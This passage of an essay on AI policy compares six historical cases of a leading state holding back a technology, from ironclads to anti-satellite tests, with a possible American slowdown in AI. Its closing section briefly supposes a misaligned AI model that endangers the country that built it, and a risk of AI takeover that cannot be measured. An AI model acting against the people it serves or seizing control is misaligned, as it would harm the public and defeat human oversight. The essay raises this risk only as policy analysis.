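The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the pledge made explicit what had been policy since then, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Defense Department strongly supported the pledge. The US military could keep its missiles and go on jamming or hacking satellites. Countries mostly attack satellites in these ways, according to New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026). The State Department called the pledge verifiable because many countries can see the debris from a destroyed satellite, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

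Thirty-seven other countries have joined the pledge, but Russia and China have not. Among the first seven countries to join, only the United States had shown that it could do what it was promising not to do, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*, published that October. The number of signatures is therefore little evidence of whether the pledge has restrained anyone.

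### What made restraint last?

A leading state can hold back a technology more safely if it has spare capacity, can see what its rivals are doing and can resume quickly. The six cases suggest that these conditions matter most when the state needs the technology.

| Case | Could the leader do without it? | Could it see what rivals did? | How soon could it respond? | How long did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
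| Ironclads | For a year or two | Yes, in detail | About two years | As long as Britain chose |
| Atomic bomb | Not in Truman's view | Poorly | — | It never began |
| Hydrogen bomb | Disputed | Tests, but not design work | About three years | It never began |
| Nuclear tests | For a while | Large tests, but not preparations | Two weeks for a small test | Almost three years |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Slowly, but it had nuclear weapons | Since 1969 |
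| Anti-satellite tests | Yes | Yes | Probably quickly | At least until 2025 |

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons survived massive Soviet cheating, although the United States could not detect it and would have needed years to rebuild its programme. Under the nuclear test moratorium, violations were easier to detect and testing could resume faster, but the moratorium collapsed as soon as one side broke it because both sides still wanted new nuclear weapons. When a leading state wants the technology, as Britain wanted ironclads, its restraint is more like a decision to go second, and the state must be able to catch up.

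These six cases are too few to prove a rule, and they are not a fair sample. Historians write about treaties, broken promises and famous quarrels, but they hear much less about proposals that never left a ministry or weapons that nobody bothered to build. The government kept the hydrogen bomb report largely secret until 1974, so for 25 years the public could not read the advice that Truman had rejected. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for controlling atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, but most accounts mention only Baruch's. The physicist Niels Bohr made the first, a year before anyone had tested a bomb.

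Missing cases could bias the record in either direction. If failed proposals are missing, restraint looks easier than it is. Quiet successes are missing too, because a state that decides not to start a programme leaves little for historians to find, and their absence makes restraint look harder than it is. The three or four successes in these six cases are therefore not a reliable estimate of the odds for AI.

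### How far does the likeness go?

Britain's policy on ironclads is the best precedent for spending a lead. Britain used the delay for research, as American labs would in a slowdown. By the time it built ironclads in large numbers, its armour plate was at least 25% stronger than France's, and its new guns could pierce any French ironclad. America's advantage in compute is its closest equivalent to Britain's shipyards, since both let a country fall behind in finished products and then catch up.

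The comparison is weaker on speed. After the attaché's report of February 1861, Britain had about four years before the first of the ten new French ships was ready, and it needed only two to finish its response. The American lead in AI models is only months, so it could disappear in the time it took officials to be sure that China had sped up and labs to return to full speed. France also had to build each ship separately, whereas a lab that has trained one model can run thousands of copies the same day. AI models also increasingly help to design their successors, which ironclads did not.

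It would also be harder to see what a rival was doing with AI than with warships or nuclear tests. A warship under construction is visible in a dockyard for two years, and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. American labs can study China's best models as long as Chinese companies keep publishing the weights, but those companies could stop.

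The biggest difference is probably commercial. Nobody had a business selling germ weapons or destroying satellites, so the government lost no tax revenue by stopping, and few voters noticed. Truman, Eisenhower and Nixon could also stop work that the government owned or paid for. AI belongs mostly to private companies whose investors expect it to earn enormous sums, and more than a billion people use it. A slowdown that let labs keep selling existing models would reduce this problem, but the companies would still give up the products they expected to sell next.

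Like nuclear tests and satellite debris, AI can endanger the country that creates it. Fallout landed on American towns and debris threatens American satellites, which gave Washington a reason to stop testing even if its rivals did not. A misaligned American model would also endanger Americans. But nobody can measure the risk of an AI takeover the way scientists measured fallout in milk and children's teeth, or the way radar operators count debris. A president who wanted to keep developing AI would therefore find that risk much easier to dismiss.

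Kennedy's standby plan is the precaution most worth copying. Before a slowdown began, the government could decide which signs of Chinese progress would end it, and the labs could keep the staff and plans needed to restart. These preparations would make it safer for the United States to stop, but they would also leave the labs with the "dry tinder" that the AI Futures Project worries about. Beijing might also take the preparations as evidence that Washington meant to race again, much as Washington viewed the Soviet preparations of 1961 once it learned of them.
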